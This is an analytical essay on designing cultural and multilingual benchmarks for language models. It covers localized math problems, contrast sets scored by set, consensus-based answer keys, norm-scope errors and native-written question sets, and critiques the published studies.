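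An example from Tomar and colleagues raises a similar doubt. Jim watches television for two hours, then reads for half as long, and does this three times a week. How many hours does he spend on both in four weeks? The model Mixtral correctly answered 36 for Jim, but failed when the name was changed to Rohan, Musa, Li, Sujin or Ken. All five wrong answers leave out "three times a week". The model may miss that phrase whenever Jim has another name, or the phrase may be missing from the single template used for all the adapted versions. The example shows only the original wording, so readers can't tell which.

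Models may also have seen the original problems in training, in which case any change could cost them points. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, provide a useful control. They took 248 of the problems in nine languages and asked native speakers for suitable names, so that Carla became Zainabu in Swahili. In a separate version they changed the numbers instead. These are the average scores over the nine languages:

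| Model | Original | New names | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2% | 89.1% | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% | 84.7% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6% | 79.5% | 74.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5% | 79.1% | 65.9% |

Changing the names lowered scores by about a point at most, while changing the numbers lowered them by up to 14, either because the models had memorized the published problems or because the new sums were harder. In the English results, the new names were presumably just other English names, yet all four models lost 1.7 or 1.8 points, about the average loss on Karim and colleagues' Haitian version. The models and the scoring differ, so the comparison is loose, but a good part of the "cultural" loss may come from changing a familiar problem.

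*Benchmarking Arabic Dialects for Math Problems* (Abo Mokh, Lynn and colleagues, 2026), the most recent experiment, combines swapping with translation. It uses 250 problems translated into Modern Standard Arabic (the written standard) and five regional varieties. One version kept the original names, places and currencies. The other replaced them with local ones and, except in Moroccan, changed the digits to those used in the eastern Arab world. With these changes, the average score of eleven models fell from 65.5% to 63.4%. GPT-5.4 went from 89.1% to 89.7%, while Atlas-Chat-2B, a small model made for Moroccan Arabic, fell from 25.1% to 19.9%.

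A steady average can hide changes in individual answers. Three Gemma models got one version right and the other wrong in 8.8% of the pairs. Abo Mokh and colleagues take this as a sign that local details change how a model reasons. But models also change their answers when they get the same question twice. In a smaller check, two attempts at the translated version disagreed about 7.5% of the time on average, and the translated and local versions disagreed about 9% of the time. Most of the switching would therefore have happened without the local details.

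Money is the one detail that stands out. When Abo Mokh and colleagues changed one detail at a time for the Gemma models, new currencies lowered scores by 3.0 points and new names by only 0.2. Changing the currency often changes the arithmetic too, since a dollar has 100 cents but a Jordanian dinar has 1,000 fils. Karim and colleagues saw models treat 0.1 Haitian gourdes as 1 gourde, possibly because gourdes rarely appear with decimals. Prices also stop making sense if the currency changes but the numbers don't. An example in *Bridging the Culture Gap* (2025) changes a debt in dollars to 100 shillings, which is less than one US dollar in Kenya or Tanzania.

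Another drawback of leaving the replacements to a language model is that it may keep choosing the same few names, foods and places, according to *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), which had three leading models adapt 60 of the problems into seven languages.

For the universal part of a test, it is better to remove a local detail than to replace it. Strong models can mostly handle an unfamiliar name, but every replacement can break the question and makes the text slightly different in each language.

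### Rewriting a biased question

The answer to this invented question is 7 in every version. What changes is how much a reader has to know to find it.

| Version | Question | Local knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coach Miller brings a gallon of lemonade to a Little League game. Every player her team has on the field drinks one cup. How many cups are left? | A baseball team fields nine players, and a US gallon is 16 cups |
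| 2 | Coach Miller brings a gallon of lemonade to a Little League game. Nine players drink one cup each. How many cups are left? | A US gallon is 16 cups |
| 3 | Coach Miller brings a jug of lemonade to a Little League game. The jug fills 16 cups. Nine players drink one cup each. How many cups are left? | None, but some of the words are American |
| 4 | A woman brings a jug of water to some children. The jug fills 16 cups. Nine children drink one cup each. How many cups are left? | None, but "cups" is ambiguous |
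| 5 | A full jug holds enough water to fill 16 cups of the same size. Nine children each fill one cup from the jug, and nobody else takes any water. How many more cups can the rest of the water fill? | None |

The first two changes matter most because they add information to the question that an American reader would already know. By the third version, the answer no longer depends on the United States. The fourth version removes unnecessary details that would make translation harder. "Little League" needs an explanation in most languages, and "lemonade" means a fizzy drink in Britain.

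The last change removes an ambiguity unrelated to culture. In version 4, "cup" could mean an amount of water or the thing people drink from, and in the second sense all 16 cups are still there. English readers easily guess the intended meaning, but a translator may have to choose a word that allows only one of the two.

The wrong options should also come from mistakes in reading or reasoning that people anywhere could make. Here they could be 9 (the cups already filled), 16 (the full jug) and 25 (the two numbers added together).

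Simple wording also helps translators keep the arithmetic correct. When native speakers reviewed the professional translations for Abo Mokh and colleagues, 4% of the Saudi problems and almost half of those in Modern Standard Arabic needed major edits or a new translation. Most of the errors came from misread English expressions for mathematical relationships. "Half as many again" is easier to mistranslate than "nine children each fill one cup". Number notation can also cause scoring errors. Moroccans write fifteen hundred as 1.500, and a program that treats the point as a decimal will mark a right answer wrong.

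### What a neutral set leaves out

Version 5 works in any country because it has no country-specific details. But people ask language models about their rent, their children's school and what to cook with the food they have at home, and the rewriting removed these details. A score of 98% in Swahili doesn't show that a model can help a parent in Dar es Salaam work out school fees.

Neutral questions also tend to be easy. When a question contains everything the reader needs, a strong model has little to get wrong, which may partly explain why scores are above 90% in so many languages. Requiring harder reasoning can restore some of the difficulty, but a low score may then reflect weak reasoning instead of weak command of the language. The designer can check this by comparing the score with the same model's score in English.

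The harder problem is who decides what is neutral. Two English speakers chose the questions in *Global PIQA*, and speakers of the other 130 varieties could then correct them or show that one didn't work. This kind of review finds distinctions that English makes and other languages don't, such as the one between melting and dissolving, but it can't find distinctions that English lacks. Korean, for example, has different everyday verbs for putting something into a tight fit and into a loose one. A Korean author might well have written a question about that, and people anywhere could probably have answered it.

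The labels for the native set have a similar slant. An item counts as culturally specific if it contains a word that doesn't translate well into English. Mentioning beans and rice doesn't make an item culturally specific, because English has common words for them. A Yoruba speaker who asked which English questions translate well into Yoruba would label different concepts as culturally specific.

Designers can reduce this bias by having speakers of several unrelated languages each draft a share of the universal questions, and keeping the questions that work in all the other languages. This takes longer, and the drafts will probably still be translated into most languages by way of English. But the set would include some things that people elsewhere consider too obvious to be cultural.

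## Writing questions on shared concepts that cultures read differently

A question about a shared concept that cultures read differently needs a separate answer key for each culture in the test. The designer picks one sign, act or word and asks the same question with the same answer options, changing only the culture. For example, Americans, Britons and Australians cross their fingers to wish for luck, but *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the sign can be deeply offensive in parts of Vietnam, particularly to women.

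An invented item could read: "In [country], a man holds up crossed fingers to a woman he has just met. What is she most likely to think he means?" The options are "good luck", "an obscene insult", "please be quiet" and "I agree". The correct answer is "good luck" for the United States, Britain and Australia, and "an obscene insult" for Vietnam. Including both readings as options helps show why a model got the question wrong. A model that answers "good luck" for Vietnam has probably applied the American reading, while one that answers "please be quiet" has made some other mistake.

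### Giving credit by set

The four versions of the question form a contrast set. The table shows how three invented models would score on it.

| Model (invented) | United States | Britain | Australia | Vietnam | Score by item | Score by set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "good luck" | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 75% | 0% |
| Always answers "an obscene insult" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 25% | 0% |
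| Knows both readings | Right | Right | Right | Right | 100% | 100% |

The first model applies the same reading everywhere, yet scores 75% by item. If the designer added Canada and Ireland, where the gesture also means luck, the model's score would rise to 83%. Scoring by set gives credit only when a model answers every version correctly, so this model scores zero.

Set scoring also makes it rare for a model to earn credit by guessing. With four options, a single guess is right one time in four, but four guesses are all right only one time in 256. However, one wrong answer fails the whole set. A model that gets each version right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets every version right in 66% of sets of four and only 43% of sets of eight. Set scores are therefore comparable only between sets of the same size. A designer can avoid this problem by using pairs, with one culture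 for each reading, such as the United States and Vietnam. Publishing the item scores as well shows whether a model missed one version of a set or all of them.

Some sets should have the same answer everywhere. Without them, a model can do well by assuming that a familiar gesture always means something shocking abroad. Yerukola and colleagues collected 288 pairs of a gesture and a country, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries, and included harmless pairs as well as offensive ones. The language models they tested identified 63 to 99% of the offensive pairs but only 1 to 61% of the harmless ones. Google's small Gemma 2B called almost everything offensive, so it scored 99% on the offensive pairs and 1% on the harmless ones. A test with only offensive pairs would have missed this failure. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but any model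 could use the same shortcut.

### Naming the culture or leaving it out

The designer also has to decide how the model learns which culture the question is about.

| Cue | Invented example | What a right answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "In Vietnam, what would a woman think if a man she had just met crossed his fingers at her?" | The model knows the Vietnamese reading |
| Language | The same question in Vietnamese, without "In Vietnam" | The model takes the language as a sign of the culture |
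| Setting | "At a family dinner in Huế, a visitor crosses his fingers at the host's sister. Why does the table go quiet?" | The model notices where the scene takes place and uses what it knows |

Models often do worse when a question doesn't name the culture. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared questions with and without an explicit cultural context and found gaps of more than 10% in most of the models it tested. A model may therefore be able to give a local reading of a concept but not do so when someone writes in Vietnamese without mentioning Vietnam.

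*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) addresses the related problem that a model's cultural answers change with the language of the prompt. This is a mistake when the question names a culture, since a question about Vietnam should get the same answer in English, Vietnamese and Swahili. When the question names no culture, the designer may want a different answer in Vietnamese.

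Language alone is a weak basis for an answer key. Spanish is the main language of some twenty countries, and someone who asks in Vietnamese may live in California. When a test measures knowledge, it is safest to name the culture in the question, and to ask the same question again without the name to see which culture the model defaults to. The difference between the two scores is also a result.

A question can still be hard when it names the place. Madhusudan and colleagues put phrases such as "In South India" in front of their questions about everyday life and let eight models answer freely. Only 13 to 21% of the answers were fully correct, and another 61 to 75% were partly correct. The scoring probably explains some of this gap, because an answer counted as only partly correct if it added details that the informants hadn't mentioned. The answer key for free answers should specify which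 additions are harmless.

A question can also give the meaning and ask for the sign. Yerukola and colleagues asked "What hand gesture is used to wish someone luck in Vietnam?" and similar questions about other countries. GPT-4 suggested a gesture that is offensive in that country in 36% of cases, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew one in 84%. But they counted an answer as wrong only if it gave the American gesture, so a model that made up a meaningless gesture would have passed. That may be why Gemma 2B, which could hardly tell harmless gestures from offensive ones, had the lowest error rate of the language models at 19%. A complete answer key lists what local people would do, and accepts "there is no special gesture" where that is true.

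### Hiding the concept in a scene

A direct question about a gesture reveals that the gesture matters. SAGE, the Chinese and Spanish benchmark by Guo and colleagues, avoids this by placing the concept in a scene without naming it. It covers 210 core concepts with 4,530 items in 15 kinds of situation, such as a film discussion, a mourning ritual, or an evening when people swap stories about the Mid-Autumn Festival and the Mexican Day of the Dead.

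Guo and colleagues wrote different questions for their three types of correspondence. When two concepts correspond fully, the model can carry the meaning over. Partial correspondence is the type closest to a shared concept that cultures read differently, and here the model has to identify where the overlap ends. In a cultural vacancy, the model has to explain the concept without using a misleading equivalent.

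They also planted traps in 83% of the multiple-choice and true/false items. Some wrong options present a symbol as meaning the same thing to everyone, and others equate a foreign custom with one at home. These are good traps because people make such mistakes. Other traps are easier to avoid. In some templates the speaker calls the other person's custom backward or ridiculous, while in another the speaker politely asks what it means. A model could choose the polite reply without knowing anything about either culture, so all the options should be equally courteous.

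The best model, GPT-4o, scored 41% in Chinese and 40% in Spanish, and the weakest, listed as LLaMA2.5-7B, scored 4% and 3%. Those lowest scores are hard to take at face value. Multiple-choice items make up 62.5% of SAGE and true/false items 20.3%. Assuming four options per multiple-choice item, and no marks at all for short answers, guessing would give:

*0.625 × 0.25 + 0.203 × 0.5 = 0.26*

Four of the seven models scored below 26% in Chinese. Traps can lower a model's score below the guessing level, but a model would have to be misled by nearly every trap to score 4%. More likely, the smaller models gave many unusable answers, since SAGE required a fixed format and counted a missing response as wrong. Designers can distinguish unusable answers from wrong ones by reporting them separately. All seven models are also old by now, with the newest from the first half of 2025.

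When Guo and colleagues then gave the models a one-sentence definition of the concept, GPT-4o's score in Chinese rose from 41% to 85%. With a detailed explanation of the cultural difference, it reached 91%. They conclude that models often have the knowledge but fail to apply it. The result doesn't quite show that, because the definition supplies knowledge as well as a reminder, and the longer explanation may come close to giving the answer. Naming the concept without defining it would test their conclusion better.

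An earlier benchmark, CUNIT, tested whether models can recognise similarities between cultures. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Do LLMs Identify Cultural Unity in Diversity?*, built 1,425 comparisons from 285 clothing and food concepts from ten countries. In one, the model must decide whether an American bridal veil is more similar to a *honggaitou*, a Chinese bride's head covering, or a *cheongsam*, a Chinese dress. Annotators listed who uses each thing, on what occasions, and what it signifies. The similarity of two concepts is the number of features they share divided by the total number of distinct features across both. If two concepts share three features and each has one more of its own, their similarity is 3 ÷ 5, or 0.6.

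On the easiest clothing comparisons, with the features supplied, people were right every time, while GPT-3.5 was right at most 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That model is outdated, but the method can still help a designer find likely counterparts. It can't show that they are interchangeable. For example, the *honggaitou* is red and the American veil is usually white, so a question about colour would have different answers for each.

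### When a community disagrees

The answer key in the crossed-fingers set marks the gesture as offensive for all of Vietnam, although it is offensive only in parts of the country.

One option is to require a high level of agreement and drop items that fall short. Madhusudan and colleagues required four of five informants to agree. In East India, informants agreed on an answer to only 276 of the 515 questions that had an agreed answer somewhere in India. The rule produces dependable answer keys, but it removes the customs people are divided about, which may matter most to anyone who has to deal with them.

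Another option is to name a smaller community, since a question with no single answer for a whole country can have one for each region. Asked for the most common gift to new parents, informants in the North of India said jewellery, those in the South said bangles, and those in the East and West said clothes.

Yerukola and colleagues had about five annotators judge each gesture in each country. They counted a gesture as offensive if at least three annotators called it rude or worse, or if just one called it hateful. Counting a single hateful vote suits a safety filter, because a gesture may be hateful to a small group that most annotators don't belong to. But it is too loose for an answer key on what a gesture means in a country. If each of five annotators had a 5% chance of wrongly calling a harmless gesture hateful, about 23% of harmless gestures would count as offensive. The annotators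 also came from the same part of the world as the country, but not necessarily from the country itself, so a Thai annotator could have judged a gesture for Vietnam.

A designer with survey data can keep the whole distribution of answers as the key. Suppose that in a survey 70% of people in a city take crossed fingers as an insult and 30% as a wish for luck. The model then has to estimate those shares, and its score is the overlap between the two distributions:

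*score = the smaller of the two shares for each answer, added up*

A model that estimates 60% and 40% scores 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.90. One that predicts that everybody would be insulted scores 0.70, although it would get full marks under a key that recorded only the majority view. The question should ask for the shares, as in "Out of 100 people in this city, how many would take it as an insult?" Asking the model for its own answer 100 times would instead measure how much its answers vary.

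The same person can answer "Would you be offended?" and "Would people here be offended?" differently, so the wording of the survey also matters. Yerukola and colleagues asked the second kind of question, which better suits an answer key about local meaning.

### Cultural consensus theory

Some informants know local customs better than others, but a designer who is still building the answer key has nothing to grade them against. In 1986, the anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder proposed cultural consensus theory to solve this problem. The theory infers shared beliefs from patterns of agreement. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati*, a study that used the method, explains that two people who keep giving the same answers are probably drawing on the same body of knowledge.

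The calculation has five steps:

1. Informants separately answer the same questions on one topic, such as the meanings of 40 gestures.
2. The designer calculates how closely each pair of informants agrees.
3. A standard statistical procedure finds the pattern that accounts for the most agreement, then the pattern that accounts for most of the rest. The size of each is its eigenvalue. If the first is at least three times the second, researchers usually conclude that the group shares one set of beliefs.
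4. Each informant gets a competence score, which measures how closely their answers follow the main pattern.
5. The designer works out the key from everyone's answers, giving more weight to informants with higher competence.

To illustrate step 3, suppose six people form two camps of three. Any two people's answers correlate at 0.8 if they are in the same camp and at 0.1 if they are in different camps. The two largest eigenvalues are 2.9 and 2.3, a ratio of 1.3, so the group has no single key. If the correlation between camps were 0.6, the eigenvalues would be 4.4 and 0.8, and the group would pass with a ratio of 5.5.

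For step 5, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, use a weighted average:

*key = sum of (competence × answer) ÷ sum of competence*

Suppose five people say whether a gesture is rude, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two people with competence scores of 0.9 and 0.8 say yes, and three with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 say no. The average weighted by competence is 1.7 ÷ 2.4 = 0.71, so the key is "yes", although most of the group said no.

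Averaging can misrepresent informants' answers on longer scales. If half the informants choose 1 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the other half choose 4, the average is 2.5, and rounding it gives an answer nobody chose. Pothugunta and Lalor acknowledge that averaging and rounding is a rough method. A weighted vote is safer for questions about what a sign means.

According to *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, the theory assumes that the group has one common truth, that people answer independently, and that all the questions are on the same topic. The first assumption is the risky one in a divided community, and the three-to-one rule doesn't always catch a violation. Suppose that in a group of twenty, eighteen people agree closely with each other, and the other two agree closely with each other but not at all with the eighteen. If correlations are 0.8 within each camp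 and 0 between them, the ratio is about 8, so the group passes easily. The two dissenters get competence scores near zero, and the answer key leaves out their reading, whether they are poor informants or the only members of a religious minority.

A negative competence score is a clearer warning, because it means someone's answers run against the main pattern. *Physician professionalism*, a comparison of how different generations of doctors define the term, treats negative scores as a sign of subgroups and accepts them if they occur in fewer than 5% of a cohort. Pothugunta and Lalor's formula drops the minus signs, so a consistent dissenter can get as much weight as a well-informed member of the majority. A designer should keep the signs and compare scores by region, religion and age.

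That takes more than five informants per culture. *Physician professionalism* needed at least 28 people in each cohort to reach 95% validity with an average competence of 0.5. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* analysed data from 392 people, after excluding those whose missing personal details would have prevented subgroup tests.

Language models used in place of these people can miss their consensus answer and understate how much they disagree. Pothugunta and Lalor asked ten models to answer questions from the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs, as someone from each of ten countries would. On questions about corruption and about science and technology, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their consensus answer on corruption matched the human one for 88% of questions in the less ethnically diverse countries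 and 80% in the more diverse ones. On science and technology, it matched for fewer than half of the questions.

Some of this agreement was to be expected because the answers were far from independent. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and each model answered every question in six wordings. But this can't fully explain the agreement, because on questions about hardship, such as going without food or medicine, the models agreed less than people did, especially in the less diverse countries.

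*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) used a model to simulate four-person panels from 20 countries and gave them 310 moral dilemmas. Every panel passed the three-to-one test, with a median ratio above 22. Yet the panels split on about one dilemma in ten, and in some countries on nearly a quarter or a third. A group can therefore pass the test overall and have no agreed answer to a particular question, so the designer also has to check the votes on each item.

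Models may be more useful for choosing which questions to show human informants than for replacing them. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) studied how people from different cultural zones rate the safety of content. They found that models can't reliably replace human raters but can help pick out the items that people should see first.

### Answer keys that reward stereotypes

If an answer key allows only one answer per country, even a well-researched one, the easiest way for a model to score well is to attach one meaning to each country and ignore the person. A model that calls crossed fingers an obscene insult in Vietnam would get full marks, but it might then tell a student in Hanoi who learned the gesture from American films that she has insulted her friend.

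*Measuring Meta-Cultural Competency* (2026) offers some evidence that models learn culture in this way. It examines how answers vary across 170 countries instead of marking single facts. According to *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, all eight models treated food like currency, as if each country had its own and shared little with its neighbours. The researchers conclude that models learn national food as a set of separate, stereotyped labels. Models and people differ less than this suggests, because the 80 people in the study also put national dishes near currency. They expected convenience foods to be similar everywhere.

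A designer can add exceptions to a contrast set so that a model scores lower if it relies on stereotypes. For example, a question could read, "Linh lives in Hanoi and watches a lot of American television. Before her friend's exam, she smiles and crosses her fingers. What does she mean?" The answer is "good luck". A model that relies only on the word "Hanoi" gets this wrong and loses credit for the set. Real informants should check the exceptions too, because an invented one may only replace one stereotype with another.

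The answer key should record whose reading it is, in what setting, and when the designer collected it. "Most of the 40 adults we asked in Huế in 2026" is a more accurate label than "Vietnam", and the date helps later users judge when the key needs checking again.

### Who follows a norm and whom it binds

Some shared concepts are rules of behaviour, and a test can include questions about how widely each rule applies. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts such questions to 21 models, using 3,323 norms in English. Of these, 2,348 are "specific" norms from 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. The other 975 are "universal" norms, such as the ban on torture, which come from human-rights treaties, medical ethics, AI safety tests and similar sources.

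The benchmark distinguishes three errors:

- **Scope inflation** is treating a specific norm as a rule for everyone.
- **Scope deflation** is treating a universal norm as the custom of one culture.
- **Scope displacement** is assigning a specific norm to the wrong culture.

Liang and colleagues used several question formats. In the first, the model labelled each norm as universal or specific. In the second, it chose from four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". In the third, it answered yes or no for each of the four countries. In the fourth, it judged false statements about the norms. The table gives the results for four of the models.

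| Model | Labelling: deflation / inflation | Choosing from a list: deflation / inflation | Yes or no per country: deflation / inflation | Harmful responses to false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 70.0% / 3.4% | 19.5% / 5.4% | 0.2% / 10.7% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.2% / 5.5% | 4.1% / 6.3% | 0.0% / 7.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.5% / 3.1% | 18.4% / 1.8% | 1.4% / 33.0% | 41.8% |
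| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3% / 7.4% | 1.6% / 6.8% | 0.9% / 15.1% | 51.2% |

The more common error depends on the question format. When the 21 models labelled norms, deflation was more common than inflation for 14 of them. When they judged each country separately, inflation was more common for all 21. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the options the models were shown. A list of countries makes a model more likely to pick one for a universal norm, while including "universal" in that list makes it less likely to approve several countries for a specific norm.

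The formats also count errors differently, which contributes to the reversal. In the yes-or-no format, a model's yes counts as inflation for any country other than the one where the norm was collected. People in Japan also avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice, so a model that correctly said yes to Japan would be marked wrong. Saying yes to one extra country is also a much smaller claim than saying the norm applies to everyone. The reversal is a good reason to use more than one format, but the designer has to check that an error means the same thing in each.

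For the last task, GPT-5.5 wrote 5,671 false statements about the norms, the models judged whether each was accurate, and GPT-5.5 classified their responses. A response counted as harmful if it accepted the false statement or corrected it with more wrong information. Six models from the Llama and Mistral families had labelled at least 97% of the norms correctly but responded harmfully to 40 to 42% of the statements. Across all 21 models, labelling accuracy was practically unrelated to the rate of harmful responses, with a correlation of 0.09. Harmful response rates ranged from 29% to 51%, excluding Claude Haiku 4.5, which often refused the task.

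The rate of harmful responses varied widely with the kind of statement. Models accepted few statements that turned a local custom into a rule for everyone, giving harmful responses to 2–17% of them. They gave harmful responses to 41–71% of statements that assigned a custom to the wrong country, and to 44–87% of statements that presented a universal norm as local.

Some of those statements may not have been false. GPT-5.5 had to write plausible statements that presented a universal norm as if it came from one culture or was unique to it. A sentence like "In Sweden, doctors must ask for a patient's consent" would be true, because it doesn't rule out the same duty elsewhere. A custom assigned to the "wrong" neighbouring country may also exist there. The judge couldn't object, because its instructions described every statement as containing a deliberate error. Liang and colleagues had people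 and two other models check the judge's classifications, but they acknowledge that these checks don't address how the statements were made. The true rate of harmful responses is therefore probably lower than 40%. A model's ability to label norms may still be a poor guide to how it responds to users, but a firmer conclusion would need statements that people had confirmed to be false.

The word "universal" is also ambiguous. It can mean that nearly everyone shares a norm or that the norm binds everyone, whether or not they share it.

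| Norm | Do people nearly everywhere share it? | Does it bind everyone? |
|---|---|---|
| Greet your friends when you meet them | Yes | No |
| Nobody may be tortured | Widely, at least in principle | Yes, under international law |
| Spouses have equal rights in marriage | No, laws and customs differ | Yes, according to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights |
| Don't stand chopsticks upright in rice | No | No |

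Liang and colleagues define universal norms as binding. But in their labelling prompt, they told the models that a universal norm "applies broadly across most human societies", and their annotator guidelines also described norms that people widely recognise and uphold. By that description, a model could reasonably label equal rights in marriage as specific, which would count as deflation under the answer key. Some of GPT-4.1's 70% may come from this confusion. A designer should ask separately whether people widely uphold a norm and whether it is binding, using a survey as the answer key for the first question and a named legal or ethical source for the second.

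Neither question is the same as asking whether a concept is universal for sorting purposes, which requires people to understand it in the same way. The benchmark's annotators rejected 1,022 of 4,345 candidate norms because they couldn't agree that the proposed label was right. Many of these, such as hospitality customs, respect for family and religious food rules, combined a common value with a local form. These are typical shared concepts that cultures read differently, so the benchmark contains few of them.

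A designer can use such norms by writing separate questions about the value and the form it takes. "Should a host offer a visitor something to eat or drink?" is about the value, and may well have the same answer in every culture tested. "How many times should the visitor refuse before accepting?" is about the form, so it needs an answer key for each culture and belongs in a contrast set.

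## Writing questions on practices of one culture

A contrast set compares readings of a practice from at least two cultures, so it can't cover a practice that belongs to only one. Translating English questions won't help either, because they rarely mention such practices. The designer needs people who know the practice to write a native set in their own language.

### Who writes the questions, and how

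Volunteers in 146 groups, mostly language-technology researchers who speak the language they wrote in, wrote the native set of *Global PIQA*. The organisers offered co-authorship instead of pay because they thought paid annotators have little incentive to write good questions. Each group supplied at least 100 items, each with a prompt, a right answer and a wrong one.

In the guidelines, the organisers asked for questions that an average native speaker could answer about the physical properties of objects. They encouraged writers to use local foods, everyday objects, religion and folklore, and to make the two answers as similar as possible without making the wrong one absurd. Many submissions weren't strictly about physical properties, so the organisers widened the test to common sense in general.

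Most groups (128) drafted all their items by hand. Some took ideas from recipe blogs, repair guides or question forums. One group spent a month adapting sentences it heard from family and friends, and another read its drafts aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded like ordinary speech.

Sixteen groups had language models draft questions and then edited the drafts. The two that reported a percentage kept 14.6% and 22.0% of the drafts. A Tamil group found the models' questions "consistently inadequate", and an Azerbaijani group used none of its model-written drafts. These reports date from 2025, and newer models may draft better questions. But a model can hardly write a question about a practice absent from its training data, so a set drafted by models would tend to miss the gaps in knowledge it is meant to find.

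At least one native speaker wrote or checked every item before submission, yet later checks still found serious errors. In two groups' sets, many answer keys were reversed. When authors reread their items at the end, they changed 7.3% of them in the original language, and the Malayalam authors replaced 22 of their 100 items because those items made no sense in Malayalam. A second reading by native speakers is therefore worthwhile.

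It also helps to have people answer the questions without seeing the answer key. Fifteen people did this for 12 of the 136 language varieties. They averaged 95%, and nobody scored below 91%. The groups that arranged this test may also have written better questions, so the result may not hold for the other 124 varieties. The best model scored 59% in Burushaski, a language of northern Pakistan, but without a human score we can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to the model rather than the questions.

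### What counts as culturally specific

The organisers labelled an item culturally specific if it met at least one of three criteria:

- It uses words that don't translate well into English, such as the names of local dishes or brands.
- It describes particular holidays, folklore, traditions or sayings.
- Its right answer probably varies by region, as with local laws and manners.

They also accepted any item that its authors had marked as specific. One organiser, a native English speaker, applied the criteria to machine translations of the items and leaned towards "specific" in borderline cases.

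The third criterion describes a shared concept that cultures interpret differently, so this label mixes two of the three classes. The "culturally sensitive" label in Global MMLU does the same.

In the official set, 59.9% of items are culturally specific, partly because the organisers picked 100 items per variety and took the culturally specific ones first. In the full collection of 29,100 items, the share was 40.8%. Even after this selection, the share ranges from 3% in Canadian French to 100% in Yoruba and Tamil, so an average over all varieties mixes very different tests.

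Another problem is that many of the labelled items mention a local practice but don't require knowledge of it. An invented example is "How do you keep *injera* soft until dinner?", with the options "wrap it in a cloth" and "leave it in the sun". Someone who has never heard of *injera*, an Ethiopian flatbread, can guess that it dries out in the sun. The designer can find such items by replacing the local word with a made-up one and giving the question to outsiders. If they still choose the right answer, the item doesn't test local knowledge.

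The Sundanese set shows why labels matter when interpreting a score. The best model scored only 70% in Sundanese, a language of western Java. Just six of the 100 items are labelled specific, so at least 24 of the model's 30 errors were on other items. Weak command of the language or faulty questions are therefore more likely explanations for the low score than poor knowledge of Sundanese life. In Tunisian Arabic, where every item is labelled specific, the best model scored 100%.

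### Local exams and short facts

Exams are a quicker source, because local experts have already written the questions. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan et al., 2024) gathered 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from school and university exams, professional licensing tests and tests for regional licences, such as driving licences. About 40% came from existing benchmarks. Native speakers checked the newly collected questions against the original documents and corrected extraction errors.

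Exam questions have already been used in practice, and their difficulty suits local candidates. But a school test in one country and a medical licensing test in another are meant for very different candidates, so scores in two languages aren't comparable. Exams also cover what institutions certify, which rarely includes customs such as how to behave at a funeral. Only 16.4% of the questions came from exams that Romanou and colleagues classed as cultural, such as those in national history.

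Each label applies to a whole exam rather than a single question, so a driving-test question about braking distance on a wet road would get the same label as one about the local speed limit. The labels also depend on the subject, so a low score in a category may only mean that the subject is hard.

History allowed a fairer comparison because some countries have separate exams on their own history and on world history. The topic changes, but the language and school system stay the same. GPT-4o did better on world history than on national history in every language with both kinds of exam except Telugu. The model is now old, but other designers can still use the method.

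Native speakers can also write short factual questions from local sources. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) contains 1,064 of these in 11 language groups. Each question requires knowledge of a particular culture and has one short answer that was established by the end of 2023 and doesn't change over time. Writers worked from material in their own language, including encyclopaedias, government sites, dictionaries and regional forums, and gave at least one source for each answer. Inspectors then looked for further sources, and native speakers reviewed every item again.

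The questions seem to be local. Chen and colleagues looked for direct evidence in English of the answers to the 913 non-English questions and found it for only 43. The model has to write its own answer, so it can't pick the most likely option from a list.

The rules also determine which parts of a culture the test covers. "In which century did this festival begin?" has one lasting answer, while "What should a guest bring to it?" may have several, which may change within a generation. In *MSQA*, history and collective memory is the largest of the five topics, with 261 questions, and social norms and customs is the smallest, with 186.

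Scores differ between languages partly because the question sets differ. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 21 models tested, scored 77 in Russian and 53 in Japanese on a measure that penalises both wrong and withheld answers. The Japanese set contains more questions on deep history and belief systems, so the gap doesn't show that Gemini would do better on Russia than on Japan with comparable questions.

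### Questions chosen because models fail them

Several teams have used models to make their questions harder. In *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), people described something from their own lives, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with a packet of tissues. A model turned each description into a four-option question, which the person revised until a chatbot got it wrong. The tool they used also suggested ways to make a question harder, such as negating it, but a negated question may test careful reading more than local knowledge.

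Five nationals of the country or region, who had mostly lived there before turning 18, then answered each question and could choose several options. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five chose the same option, which left 1,227 of the 2,486 questions. Madhusudan and colleagues used the same threshold in India, and it has the same drawback of removing disputed customs.

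Chiu and colleagues wrote a simple program that was not given the question and chose the answer option most closely associated with the name of the culture. It scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. If only one option in a question about Korea sounds Korean, a model can pick it without knowing Korean customs. Designers should check for this weakness and take wrong options from the same culture as the right one.

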